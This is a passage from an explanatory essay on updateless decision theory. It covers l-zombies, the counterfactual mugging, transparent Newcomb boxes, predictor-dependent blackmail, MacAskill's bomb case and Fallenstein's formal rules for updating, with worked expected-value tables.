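So we needn't doubt our own position just because a deceived mind exists with the same evidence, or because there are many possible l-zombies. Their number doesn't tell us how probable it is that we are among them. Schwarz argues that evidence can support a conclusion without proving it only if we start out biased against situations in which that evidence misleads us. An l-zombie's situation would be about as misleading as any could be.

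His argument from earlier beliefs works for someone who was sure of existing before Omega tossed the coin. But it doesn't help someone whose existence depends on how the coin landed, because they had no better evidence at any earlier time.

### When the mistake does harm

The decisions l-zombies would make usually affect nothing, so their mistakes are harmless. Fallenstein gives a version of the counterfactual mugging in which their mistakes do harm.

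Omega tosses a coin that has only a 1/1000 chance of landing heads. It lands heads, and Omega offers the agent a choice between saving humanity, by creating a benevolent superintelligent AI, and destroying it. But before the toss, Omega predicted what the agent would choose after heads. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have done the opposite of what it predicted. (It would also have destroyed humanity if it had been unable to make a confident prediction.)

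| Choice after heads | Heads (probability 0.001) | Tails (probability 0.999) | Prior probability that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save humanity | Humanity survives | Humanity dies | 0.001 |
| Destroy humanity | Humanity dies | Humanity survives | 0.999 |

An agent that updates on heads considers only the first column of outcomes, so it saves humanity, whereas an agent that follows UDT destroys humanity.

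Suppose the coin landed tails. Then nobody is standing in front of Omega being told that it landed heads. If Omega made its prediction without running a simulation, the agent that hears "heads" is an l-zombie, but Omega still acts on what that agent would have chosen. If l-zombies conclude that they exist, that the coin landed heads and that they should therefore save humanity, then humanity dies in the tails world, which had a prior probability of 0.999.

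Bayes' theorem shows where the two sides part. For any evidence *E*,

*P*(heads | *E*) = 0.001 · *P*(*E* | heads) / [0.001 · *P*(*E* | heads) + 0.999 · *P*(*E* | tails)].

The evidence "someone is physically experiencing being told heads" has probability 1 given heads and 0 given tails, so it raises the probability of heads to 1. The evidence "a mind with this input would believe that the coin landed heads" has probability 1 either way, so it leaves the probability of heads at 0.001. Fallenstein holds that the agent, considered as a mathematical process, has only the second kind of evidence, because the process exists equally in both worlds.

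A defender of updating can reply that the real agent has the first kind as well. Schwarz describes a family of views on which what you ought to believe can depend on facts your mind can't detect. Someone looking at a red wall in normal light may have evidence that it is red, even though a white wall under red light would look the same to them. Similarly, an agent that really hears "heads" may have evidence that an l-zombie lacks. But as Schwarz also notes, one couldn't build an agent that believes one thing about the red wall and another about the white wall if its mind can't tell them apart. Nor could one build an agent that saves humanity when it is really there and destroys humanity when Omega is merely working out what it would do, because the agent gets the same input in both cases and so makes the same choice. Even if the agent is entitled to be certain of heads, that doesn't let it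 choose differently in the two worlds.

The example doesn't depend on Omega being perfect. Suppose it always makes a prediction and is right with probability *q*. The prior probability that humanity is saved is 0.999*q* if you choose destruction and 0.001 + 0.999(1 − *q*) if you choose rescue. Choosing destruction is more likely to save humanity if *q* is greater than about 0.5005, which is barely better than guessing.

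### Choosing destruction and being sad about it

Fallenstein's advice is to choose destruction and "be deeply sad about it", even though that option has a 99.9% prior chance of saving humanity. Sadness is appropriate because feelings, unlike choices, occur only where someone has them. If a conscious agent is announcing that it chooses destruction, the coin landed heads and humanity is about to die. If the coin landed tails, humanity is safe, but the agent that would have felt cheerful about the choice doesn't exist.

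The agent should likewise believe that the coin landed heads, because every agent that really has this belief is right. But its choice also determines what happens if the coin lands tails, so it should choose as if it had never updated.

One reader thought that a person who makes a good moral choice should be happy about it, because this shows that their feelings agree with their preferences, and because being happy is nicer than being sad. The second reason is a fair one for cheering the agent up. But the agent wanted humanity to survive, and humanity won't survive in the only world where the agent feels anything, so being happy there wouldn't agree with the agent's preferences.

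A more serious worry is that such beliefs are useless. Fallenstein was partly replying to Dai's *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* (2010), which concerns a possible barrier that stops civilisations from spreading through space. A participant in the discussion there asked whether there was any reason, apart from "our obsession with subjective anticipation", to call a fact good or bad news beyond what it implies for policy. Fallenstein accepts that updateless reasoning gives the right decisions without such beliefs, but still wants a picture of what the physical world is like, for its own sake.

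An agent's belief about which world is actual still gives the right answer for every choice that affects only the agent's own world, such as an ordinary bet on how the coin landed. It conflicts with UDT only when something like Omega's prediction makes the choice affect another world.

When it does, everyone who physically faces Fallenstein's choice and follows the advice destroys humanity. The policy saves humanity only in worlds where nobody had to choose. Fallenstein takes the 0.999 to outweigh this drawback. That won't persuade someone who thinks a choice should do some good in at least one world where a person actually makes it, and the l-zombie argument gives them no further reason to change their mind.

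### A sky that was always blue

Fallenstein's earlier view would have avoided part of this conclusion. In 2010, Fallenstein thought the only good reason to pay Omega was that anyone who expected such an offer would want to make themselves into someone who would pay. That reason applies only if there was a time when they didn't yet know how the coin had landed.

Suppose Omega asks you for $100 and explains that it tossed the coin a million years ago. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have turned the sky green, and the reward for paying would have arrived in that green-skied world. But the sky is blue. You have seen it all your life, and so has everyone else. There was never a day on which you could have looked ahead and expected to gain by becoming someone who pays in this situation. According to the 2010 view, you should keep the money. (The original example involved an AI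 and a digit of pi instead of a coin, with a purple Alpha Centauri where the later version has a green sky.)

By 2014 Fallenstein had come to think that you should pay. The 2010 argument relies on your always having known that the sky is blue, which assumes that you aren't an l-zombie. If the coin had landed the other way, the person who grew up under a blue sky would have been an l-zombie, who never existed but whose choice Omega could still have worked out. Any reason you have for refusing, such as "I have always seen a blue sky", would also have led that l-zombie to refuse, and the green-skied world would have lost the reward. You can't arrange for only real people to reason like this. Fallenstein's second reason for the change of mind was that attempts to formalise updating give absurd results when an agent can influence whether it exists.

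The blue-sky case separates two arguments for paying that ordinary versions of the mugging combine. The argument from commitment requires a past self who didn't know the result and would have wanted a promise to pay. The l-zombie argument requires only a link between what the agent would do and what Omega does, so it covers more cases. But it lacks the feature that makes commitment appealing to people who aren't already sympathetic to UDT. An agent that pays in an ordinary mugging can at least say that it is keeping to a plan it would have made for its own benefit, but in the blue-sky case no real person was ever in a position to make such a plan.

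Someone who prefers the commitment argument may be able to extend it slightly. A later commenter pointed out that you can know that the sky is blue without knowing what this implies. Before Omega explained the rules, you might have thought it just as likely that blue was the winning colour and green the losing one. Knowing the colour would then have given you no evidence about whether you had won, and you would have had as much reason to become a payer as anyone waiting for an ordinary coin toss. The disagreement returns only if we add that everyone has always known what the colours mean.

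### Whether an unrun program can decide anything

Many readers thought l-zombies don't make sense. One objection was that a program has to run before it can do anything, and once it runs it is no longer an l-zombie. A calculator that nobody switches on will never display the sum of 6 and 9, even if we are certain that it works.

Garrabrant answered that a decision procedure has an output even if nobody runs it, although we may not know what it is, just as pi has a googolth digit (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros) that nobody has calculated. The objector said this was a poor analogy because calculating pi doesn't change its digits, but running a program does change whether it has ever produced an output. In the objector's view, a program that is never run has no output, only something that *would be* its output if it ran.

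To make its prediction, Omega needs only a true answer to the question of what the agent would do. It can act on that answer whether one calls it an output or a merely hypothetical one. Another participant noted that statisticians have constantly asked such questions since they began to study what a plot of land would have yielded with a different fertiliser.

The same objector also accused Fallenstein of mixing two levels of counterfactual. We first imagine a world in which nobody runs a certain program. To find out what the program would output there, we have to imagine, from within that world, a second world in which somebody runs it. The program outputs "I am conscious" only in the second world, where the claim is true. In the first world it is unconscious, but it also outputs nothing. To get a zombie that wrongly claims to be conscious, we have to combine the claim from the second world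 with the lack of consciousness from the first.

This is a good objection to the idea that l-zombies hold false beliefs. No mind ever thinks "I exist" and is mistaken, so Fallenstein has no such error to excuse. The sceptical problem therefore looks much less threatening, and people can trust their experience without first showing that l-zombies' errors are harmless.

It does less damage to the coin example. In a tails world nobody runs the agent's program with the input "heads", but there is still a fact about whether the program would choose rescue or destruction given that input, and Omega acts on that fact. This describes the whole problem without mentioning any zombie's beliefs. We do have to drop Fallenstein's talk of a mathematical process that "has to make a decision in both worlds", because the decision takes place only in the heads world. In the tails world, Omega acts on what the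 decision would have been, and UDT counts that as a reason to choose destruction. The l-zombie makes this reason easier to picture, but someone who rejects the updateless rule can accept everything true that l-zombies illustrate and still choose rescue.

### Doubting one's own experience

If the agent isn't supposed to use the fact that it is conscious, it may seem to have to be agnostic about whether it is experiencing anything. Few people could do this sincerely. Fallenstein couldn't, and gave actually *feeling* experiences as a reason for refusing to give up updating.

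Garrabrant tried to remove the problem by denying that there is any real difference between run and unrun computations. In his view, we are all computations that would think what we are thinking if something ran them, and nothing runs any of us in a deeper sense. L-zombies are then as meaningless as p-zombies, since an unrun computation has everything that makes us conscious. Similarly, another commenter observed that people in a universe without "reality fluid" would have the same evidence for it that we have.

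This denies the plain argument's premise that only physically existing minds have experiences. The premise does have a weakness, since anyone who accepts it needs to explain when a physical system counts as running a given mind. One reader remarked that under a suitable interpretation, the random motion of the molecules in a cup of tea runs any program. Fallenstein had no rule to propose and saw this as a reason to take the view that all mathematical structures exist on an equal footing more seriously. But the lack of a precise rule doesn't show that there is no real difference between systems that run a mind and systems that don't, since people can tell that a switched-off calculator isn't adding even if they can't define computation.

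haskallcurry, a later forum user, draws nearly the opposite lesson. An algorithm is the same whether or not anything runs it. If people really know that they exist, perhaps that knowledge comes from consciousness and not from the algorithm. In a note that the writer admits is vague, haskallcurry takes this to show that running an algorithm can't be what produces consciousness, so that language models and other software can't be conscious. That is a lot to conclude from an imaginary creature. Someone could hold instead that consciousness depends on an algorithm *and* on something physically running it, which is the assumption that Fallenstein started from.

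UDT doesn't require an agent to be agnostic about which world is actual. The agent can be certain that it is conscious and that the coin landed heads, and still ask which policy would have been best under the prior. But it needs a reason to ask this once it knows which action is best given what it has observed. Doubt about its own existence would be one reason. Another might be an argument that agents should evaluate policies rather than individual actions.

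### The agent as the predictor's simulation

Another argument for paying is that an agent that sees tails might not be in a tails world, even if it can be sure that it exists. Suppose that in Nesov's original mugging, Omega predicts by simulation. If the coin lands heads, Omega runs a detailed copy of the agent, shows the copy a coin that has landed tails, asks it for $100 and observes whether it pays. Suppose also that the copy is conscious and can't tell that it is in a simulation. An agent that sees tails then has to consider that it might be the copy.

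The two worlds are equally likely, and each contains exactly one mind that sees tails. That mind is the original agent in the tails world and the simulation in the heads world. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be either, seeing tails doesn't change its probability for heads. If it is the original, paying costs it $100. If it is the simulation, paying causes Omega to give the original $10,000. The expected gain is $4,950, the same as before the toss, so even a causal decision theorist who updates on everything should pay, provided the simulation cares about the original. In Fallenstein's example, an agent told "heads" would likewise have a 0.999 chance of being a simulation in a tails world, and an updateful agent would choose destruction.

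This result is attractive to anyone who wants to pay without giving up updating. It doesn't rely on unreal branches or on minds that nobody runs, but it does need some assumptions about probability and self-interest that aren't obvious.

Suppose Omega asks for $101 after tails and pays only $100 after heads, so that paying loses $0.50 on average, and suppose it runs two simulations after heads instead of one. On the usual way of counting, the agent has a 2/3 chance of being a simulation. It seems the agent should pay, because 2/3 × $100 is more than 1/3 × $101. A participant in a forum discussion used this to argue that the approach recommends a losing bet. A defender of the approach replied that the two simulations produce only one reward between them, so the full $100 can't be credited to each. Dividing the credit equally gives 2/3 × $50, or about $33.33, against a cost of about $33.67,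 so the agent correctly refuses.

The assumption that a simulation would care about the original is also open to doubt. The defender thought a self-interested person should want what is best for anyone with the same identity, including an original they diverged from only a few seconds earlier. The critic thought physical and causal continuity are part of what makes someone the same person, and would not be consoled, if about to be thrown into the sun, to hear that a perfect simulation would follow.

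Schwarz's position threatens the reply in a different way. If you were sure before the toss that you were an ordinary person, and you should remain sure after someone creates a duplicate with the same evidence, then you shouldn't give a 50% probability to being Omega's simulation. You should conclude that you are the original and that the coin landed tails. Schwarz points out that otherwise people could manipulate their beliefs by having copies made. Someone who had found a lump in their neck could order a hundred duplicates with harmless lumps, and become confident that their own was harmless. (He does allow that when a person splits, each of the resulting people inherits the earlier person's beliefs. If Omega's simulation counts as a continuation of the agent in that sense, his argument wouldn't rule out being the simulation.)

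Someone might reply that the agent has no fact to be unsure of. According to *Notes on Can you control the past*, when an algorithm runs in many places in the universe, there is no additional fact about which of them is really you. On this view, the agent that sees tails is both the original and the simulation, to the extent that both exist. But the view concerns algorithms that physically run in several places, so it doesn't imply that you are also present where Omega merely has a file about you.

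A variant with a third party shows more clearly what the simulation contributes. Omega now predicts without simulating anyone, but if the coin lands heads, your friend Bill, who has no money and no influence on Omega, will simulate you being asked for money after tails. When you see tails, you could be the original or Bill's simulation, so you are again unsure how the coin landed. A causal decision theorist still refuses, because paying costs $100 if you are the original and achieves nothing if you are the simulation, for an expected loss of $50. An evidential decision theorist pays, because if you are Bill's simulation, your paying is strong evidence that Omega predicted payment and gave the original $10,000. When Omega runs the simulation, the agent is unsure about the coin and its choice also has a causal effect on the reward. Bill's simulation creates only the uncertainty, which is enough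 to make evidential decision theory pay but not causal decision theory.

Without Bill, the answer depends on whether Omega can predict an agent without running it. Garrabrant leaned towards thinking that it can't. In that case an l-zombie could never affect the world, because predicting it would require running it, and it would then no longer be an l-zombie. Another reader imagined someone who claims to have no program for running JavaScript, only one that examines JavaScript code and reports what the result would be if the code ran. But such a program does run JavaScript. Similarly, a prediction that reproduces every step of a mind's thinking seems to be a way of running that mind.

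Most predictions don't require running a copy of the thing being predicted. Someone who has seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200 can reasonably expect it to turn 10,000 into 20,000, without having its code or running it. Fallenstein gave the example of Yudkowsky, whose forum comments are enough to make a reader fairly confident that he would pay in a counterfactual mugging, without anyone creating a copy of him.

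Shortcuts of this kind can't be infallible. As a critic of Fallenstein's 2010 argument pointed out, for any shortcut one could design a mind that always does the opposite of what the shortcut predicts. But the mugging requires only a predictor slightly better than chance, and a psychologist might be able to predict that well using a questionnaire.

The simulation reply does not apply when Omega predicts from a questionnaire or old forum comments. In that case no mind in the heads world sees tails, so an agent that sees tails can conclude that the coin landed tails, and paying is again worth −$100 to an updateful agent. Such an agent has to find out how Omega makes its predictions before it can decide, even when the sums of money and Omega's accuracy are the same. The defender of the simulation approach accepted this and said that the answer *should* depend on how Omega works. The critic objected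 that the value of paying would then depend on unanswerable questions about how detailed a calculation must be before it counts as a person. UDT avoids those questions because it tells the agent to pay whether Omega has built a copy of it or only read its comments.

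## Observations that depend on the agent's own policy

In the counterfactual mugging, the agent's policy has no effect on how the coin lands. In other cases, the policy affects what the agent sees, because a predictor works out how the agent would respond to an observation and uses that prediction to decide whether to show it to the agent.

The best-known example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The first box contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the second box full. Otherwise, the second box is empty. The predictor is right 99% of the time.

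Suppose the agent looks and sees the million. Taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking only the second brings $1,000,000, so an updateful agent takes both. Evidential decision theorists also take both, though they take only the second box in the ordinary version. Here they can already see the million, so their choice gives them no new evidence about whether it is there.

A policy also has to cover the case in which the second box is empty, which makes four policies in all.

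| If the second box is full | If it is empty | What the agent usually sees | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | Full box | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | Full box | $990,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | Empty box | $11,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | Empty box | $10,010 |

Causal and evidential decision theorists always take the $1,000, so their expected winnings are $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues point out that either would choose to commit in advance to leaving the $1,000 if the second box is full, since this would raise their expected winnings to $990,010.

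The earlier proof that updateful and updateless agents usually agree rested on two assumptions. The mugging violates the assumption that the value of each world depends only on what the agent does there. Transparent boxes violate the other one, that the policy has no influence on how likely each observation is. If *V(o, a)* is the value of doing *a* after observing *o*, the expected utility of a policy is now

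EU(*π*) = Σ_o *P*(*o* | *π*) · *V*(*o*, *π*(*o*)).

An updateful agent picks the act with the highest *V* for whatever it has observed. It ignores the weight *P*(*o* | *π*), which for a full box is 0.99 if the agent would leave the $1,000 and 0.01 if it would take it. An updateless agent gives up the $1,000 when the box is full, because this policy makes a full box far more likely. This is worthwhile if the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

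### Planning for something the plan prevents

If the predictor never makes mistakes, an agent whose policy includes "if the second box is full, take both" will never see the second box full, so it will never use that instruction. The instruction still matters, because it leads the predictor to leave the box empty. Deterrence works in much the same way, since a country may never have to retaliate if everyone knows that it would.

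Such an instruction is hard to evaluate by updating. Seeing a full box and taking both has probability zero, so an evidential decision theorist cannot condition on it. A causal decision theorist can still do the calculation, but only by imagining that an infallible predictor has made a mistake. An agent that saw a full box while firmly intending to take both would have to conclude either that the predictor was fallible or that its own intention would not be carried out.

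The exact wording of the predictor's rule matters here. Suppose the predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box, whatever the agent sees. An agent could then decide to take both boxes if the second is full and only the second if it is empty, which would make every prediction wrong. Meacham's solution was to forbid such policies. MacDermott and colleagues instead make the prediction depend on the agent's policy and not on its eventual act. Their predictor asks only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and every policy gives a definite answer to that, including the contrary one. (The contrary policy is the last in the table. An agent that follows it usually finds the second box empty, takes only that box and goes home with nothing.)

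*Embedded Agency* describes the general situation as a contest over who controls whom. A predictor that reveals its predictions can steer an agent by choosing which of several self-fulfilling predictions to announce. But how the agent would respond to each prediction determines which ones are self-fulfilling, so an agent that chooses its responses well can leave the predictor with only options that are good for the agent.

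### Looking at a full box and picturing an empty one

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) gives a peculiar account of how an agent they call Fiona reasons when she sees the million. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* quotes her reasoning. Fiona regards her current thoughts as the procedure she runs on seeing a full box, and she knows that the predictor has examined this procedure. She imagines two scenes. If the procedure leads to taking one box, the second box is probably full and her brain is really running the procedure. If it leads to taking both, the second box is probably empty and her brain is running the procedure for empty boxes instead. She prefers the first scene, so she leaves the $1,000.

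Fiona trusts her eyes and believes throughout that the box in front of her is full. But she doesn't hold this belief fixed when she imagines acting differently, even though she doesn't think she can send signals into the past.

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz thinks she should. He asks what you would get if you took only the second box when it was plainly empty. The natural answer is an empty box, but Yudkowsky and Soares seem committed to saying that you would find a million in it. Schwarz recommends that they drop such claims and instead evaluate an act by supposing that FDT recommends it. The theory would then give the same advice without an unusual view of what "would" means, and it would be clearer that the advice isn't based on the consequences of the act itself.

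An updateless agent can leave the $1,000 without reasoning as Fiona does. According to MacDermott and colleagues, she makes her choice because she doesn't condition on what she sees, not because of FDT's special notion of causation. An updateless causal decision theorist would make the same choice. It would compare the policies as they stood before the predictor filled the boxes, so it would never need to imagine the full box as empty.

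### When refusing blackmail pays

The earlier blackmail case can show how much the predictor's accuracy matters. The blackmailer still demands $100 and sends a threat only if it predicts that the victim will pay, but its predictions are now right only 60% of the time. Carrying out the threat would cost the victim an amount *D*.

- A victim whose policy is to pay receives a threat with probability 0.6, and so expects to lose 0.6 × $100 = $60.
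- A victim whose policy is to refuse receives a threat with probability 0.4, and so expects to lose 0.4 × *D*.

Refusing is the better policy if *D* is less than $150, so an updateless agent refuses below that amount and pays above it. Once the threat has arrived, paying costs $100 and refusing costs *D*, so an updateful agent pays whenever *D* is more than $100. The two rules conflict only if *D* is between $100 and $150. If it is $120, for example, refusers lose $48 on average and payers lose $60, even though every refuser who receives a threat would save $20 by paying.

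For a blackmailer with accuracy *q*, refusing is the better policy when *D* is below $100 × *q* / (1 − *q*).

| Blackmailer's accuracy | Refusing is the better policy if *D* is below |
|---|---|
| 50% | $100 |
| 60% | $150 |
| 75% | $300 |
| 90% | $900 |
| 99% | $9,900 |

At 50% accuracy the blackmailer is guessing, so refusing does nothing to prevent threats, and the updateless threshold is the same as the updateful one.

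Soares and Fallenstein give an example with an AI that trades on the stock market. A researcher who has the AI's source code can release a virus that will cost the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each unless the AI pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher predicts perfectly whether the AI would pay, and releases the virus only if it would. An AI that follows CDT would pay once the virus was out, so the researcher releases it and collects the money. An AI that would refuse never encounters the virus. If the damage to the AI is exactly $150 million, refusing is still the AI's better policy against any researcher whose predictions are right more than 60% of the time.

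Schwarz considers this kind of refusal insane. In his version, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and the blackmailer demands a single payment of $1. You will never be in a similar situation again. FDT advises you to refuse because a person who refuses would probably not have received the demand. Schwarz answers that you have already received it, so you can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

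Schwarz's example works against UDT only if the blackmailer predicts very accurately. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if the blackmailer makes fewer than about one mistake per million predictions. Schwarz stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable, so the case is fair, but an updateless agent would pay an ordinary blackmailer the dollar. He also admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

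According to Schwarz, changing what agents care about is another way to make blackmailers leave them alone. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse under CDT, and a blackmailer who can predict this won't threaten them. Such pride might explain why refusing feels right to many people, but it doesn't settle what a victim who cares only about the money should do.

In another of his examples, the agent's existence depends on the policy. You are deciding whether to have a child, which you know would make your life miserable. You have reason to think your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, there is a good chance you wouldn't exist. You would rather be miserable than not exist, so according to FDT you should have the child.

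Suppose a miserable life with a child is worth 40 to you and a childless life 100, and that a policy of not having children would give you a 70% chance of never existing. The policy of having a child is then worth 40, and the policy of not having one is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30. But everyone alive to make the choice would gain 60 by remaining childless. A reader objected that the story leads to a regress, since each father needs a father who reasoned the same way, and the first in the line would have had no reason to accept a miserable life. Schwarz replied that he hadn't meant the connection between father and child to be certain, and that he couldn't see even a statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here.

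### The bomb in the left-hand box

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) presents a hard case for an updateless agent. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to predict your choice, and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

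CDT and EDT both recommend taking Right and paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if that were your response to seeing a bomb, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not placed the bomb. The updateless calculation gives the same answer. A policy of taking Right costs you $100 almost every time, while a policy of taking Left kills you once in 10²⁴ times, so Left is better unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶.

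MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the act with the best result if you know your situation and exactly what each act would bring you. FDT violates this principle because it recommends Left even when you know that Left means death and Right costs $100.

In the comments, Dai noticed that the description doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb, it takes Left, and your response to a bomb has no effect on the prediction. A bomb in Left then means that the predictor has made one of her rare mistakes, and UDT also recommends Right. The two sides disagree only if the simulation sees a bomb too. You might then be the simulation, but Dai thinks that a person who is selfish in the ordinary way should still take Right, because the simulation will cease to exist whatever it chooses, while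 taking Left will kill you if you are real. UDT can't give this answer because it assigns values to whole worlds and can't mark one of the people in them as "me". Another commenter pointed out that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before looking. Dai agreed, but didn't know how to reply to someone who says they never made that commitment.

Abram Demski, Garrabrant's co-author on *Embedded Agency*, defended taking Left. He compared MacAskill's objection to the complaint of a gambler who has just lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. The bet was good, even though it looks bad in hindsight. Demski also thinks a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it. Here the account includes the predictor's failure rate and implies that agents who would take Left almost never find a bomb there. If you knew only that Left would kill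 you and Right would cost $100, this would be a different problem under FDT, which would presumably recommend Right.

The gambling analogy leaves out what makes the case so hard. A gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, but you can still save your life for $100. You are more like a gambler who has lost but could leave the casino without paying. Demski could reply that a casino able to foresee this would never have accepted the bet. That is a good reason to be someone who pays, but the dispute is about whether it is also a reason to pay once you have lost. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* similarly argues that a blackmail victim who has already received a threat has no obvious reason to care that people like them rarely receive one.

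Schwarz's criticism is about how to measure success. People who must choose whether to pay a blackmailer do better if they follow CDT, and so do people who face a bomb. FDT looks better only if we also count how often its followers end up in such situations. Schwarz prefers to compare how well theories do across many decision problems, however the agents came to face them. He concedes that he can't prove this is the right test.

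Even if we count how often agents face each problem, the result depends on what the world is like. Schwarz imagines someone who offers good options to CDT agents and only bad ones to FDT agents. In *Newcomb's Revenge* (2022), Schwarz also rejects the argument that, because one-boxers' disposition makes a difference only in Newcomb's problem, they do better overall.

MacAskill prefers to judge acts and dispositions separately. If you could choose your disposition before the predictor examined you, being disposed to take Left might be best for you, but taking Left would still be the wrong act. Demski finds this division unstable because he thinks the best policies should lead to the best acts. The debate was still going in June 2026, when one side of an exchange at *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* held that decision theories concern which decisions are sensible, not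 which dispositions are desirable. The other side objected that this wins the argument by definition.

### What Alice would have seen

The agents in these cases have to ask what would have happened if they had observed something else. *Embedded Agency* calls this an *observation counterfactual*, as opposed to an action counterfactual, which is about what would happen if the agent did something else. Its main example is Garrabrant's card game, in which Alice does better overall by hiding low cards from Bob.

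Bob has to state the probability *p* that the card is high. He loses *p*² dollars if it is low and (1 − *p*)² if it is high, so he does best by stating his true belief. Alice loses *p*² dollars either way, so she wants *p* to be as small as possible. They play only once, and Bob understands how Alice thinks but can't see her face.

If the card is low and Alice shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob would recognise a hidden card as high, say 1 and cost her $1. This policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says ½ and she loses 25 cents whichever card she has. Hiding a low card therefore costs her 25 cents but saves her 75 cents in the world where the card is high.

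She benefits from secrecy only because the penalty is squared. If she lost *p* dollars instead of *p*², both policies would cost her 50 cents on average.

Alice's policy doesn't affect which card she gets, so the game is structured like the mugging, not the transparent boxes. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging*, Garrabrant prefers this game to the mugging because Omega seems to be trying to trick the agent, whereas Alice creates the situation herself to keep a secret.

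### Benefits to oneself and benefits to other possible selves

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski (2018) separates *all-upside* cases, in which ignoring an observation helps the agent in its actual situation, from *mixed-upside* cases, in which it helps only the agent's other possible selves. One of his all-upside examples is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can work out the prediction, which is much like seeing into the box. The mugging is mixed-upside because the only self that would benefit is one the agent no longer believes is real.

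A commenter thought that other possible selves benefit in both kinds of case. In the commenter's view, the cases differ because an agent facing Omega exists whether or not it pays, while an agent facing a predictor's box can make its own situation impossible by choosing differently. Demski agreed and added that an all-upside choice replaces some possible worlds with better ones, while a mixed-upside choice is a gamble.

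Demski says that people have constructed theories that are updateless in all-upside cases but not in the others. Such a theory would be convenient because it would let an agent refuse blackmail from a perfect predictor without also giving Omega $100 for the sake of a world that doesn't exist. A commenter replied that an agent able to modify itself wouldn't keep such a theory. If it expected to face the mugging tomorrow, the commenter argued, it would accept an offer to become an agent that pays, so a self-modifying AI would soon become fully updateless. Demski wasn't sure that full updatelessness is possible for agents that are uncertain about mathematics, and was prepared to give up stability under self-modification if necessary.

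It is also unclear when an agent should follow an updateless policy. One option is to follow it only if it leaves the agent at least as well off in every possible world. This works well if the predictor never errs, because agents that leave the $1,000 then always get the million, and agents that refuse blackmail never receive threats. But if the predictor is wrong even once in a trillion trillion times, there is a world in which an agent that would have left the $1,000 finds an empty box, while one that would have taken it finds a full one. The updateless policy does worse in that world, so the agent goes back to taking both boxes. It is hard to believe that such a tiny chance of error should matter so much. But at 60% accuracy, refusing blackmail is plainly a gamble, because four refusers in ten still receive the threat.

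Another option is to be updateless only when one's policy influences how likely one is to make the observation. This gives the updateless answer for transparent boxes and for blackmail, even with fallible predictors, and it allows the agent to refuse to pay Omega $100 because nothing the agent does affects the coin. But it also requires the agent to take the box with the bomb and burn to death, a far greater loss than $100, because the agent's response to a bomb influences whether it sees one.

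They would also do badly in a symmetrical version of the mugging, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, which the wiki entry credits to two forum members, Chris Leong and Cousin_it. Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 however it lands. It then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 either way, and an agent that always refuses gets nothing. The policy as a whole is all-upside, but each payment taken separately is mixed-upside, because once the coin has landed, handing over the $100 benefits only the self that would have seen the other side. Anyone who accepts only all-upside updatelessness has to decide whether to judge the policy or the payment, and judging the payment means giving up a guaranteed $9,900.

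## Ruling worlds out and ceasing to care about them

An agent that sees tails and keeps its $100 gives no weight to the heads world. It might believe that there is no heads world, so nobody could receive the $10,000, or it might accept that the heads world is as real as its own but not care what happens there. Textbooks describe updating as a change of belief, but an agent that kept the probability of heads at 0.5 and stopped valuing what happens after heads would make the same choice. We also can't tell the two agents apart by offering them ordinary bets, because both would back tails at any odds.

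The difference still matters, because evidence can show that a belief is false but not that an agent cares about the wrong things. Someone who still gives weight to the heads world after seeing tails seems to have missed a fact if updating is a change of belief. But if updating is a change in what the agent cares about, that person has missed nothing, and a defender of updating needs another argument for why they should stop caring about the heads world.

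### Two rules that usually agree

Fallenstein formalized both readings by adding one element to a simplified version of UDT. In this *simple updateless decision theory*, a decision problem consists of the possible worlds and their prior probabilities, the situations in which the agent might have to act, the acts available in each situation, the outcome each policy would produce in each world, and how good each outcome is. The agent then applies the usual updateless rule.

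This description doesn't include whether anyone experiences a given situation in a given world, which an agent that updates needs to know. So let *M(w, π)* be 1 if an agent with policy *π* makes the observation in question in world *w*, and 0 if it doesn't. (Fallenstein also allows values in between, for theories on which some experiences are more real than others.) An agent might now maximise any of three quantities.

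| Rule | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Simple updateless | Σ_w *P*(*w*) · *U*(*w*, *π*) |
| Naive Bayesian | Σ_w *P*(*w*) · *M*(*w*, *π*) · *U*(*w*, *π*) / Σ_w *P*(*w*) · *M*(*w*, *π*) |
| Pseudo-Bayesian | Σ_w *P*(*w*) · *M*(*w*, *π*) · *U*(*w*, *π*) |

An agent following the naive Bayesian rule updates by changing its beliefs. It rules out the worlds in which it doesn't make the observation and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Under the pseudo-Bayesian rule, the agent keeps its prior but stops caring about the worlds in which it doesn't make the observation, counting everything in them as worth zero.

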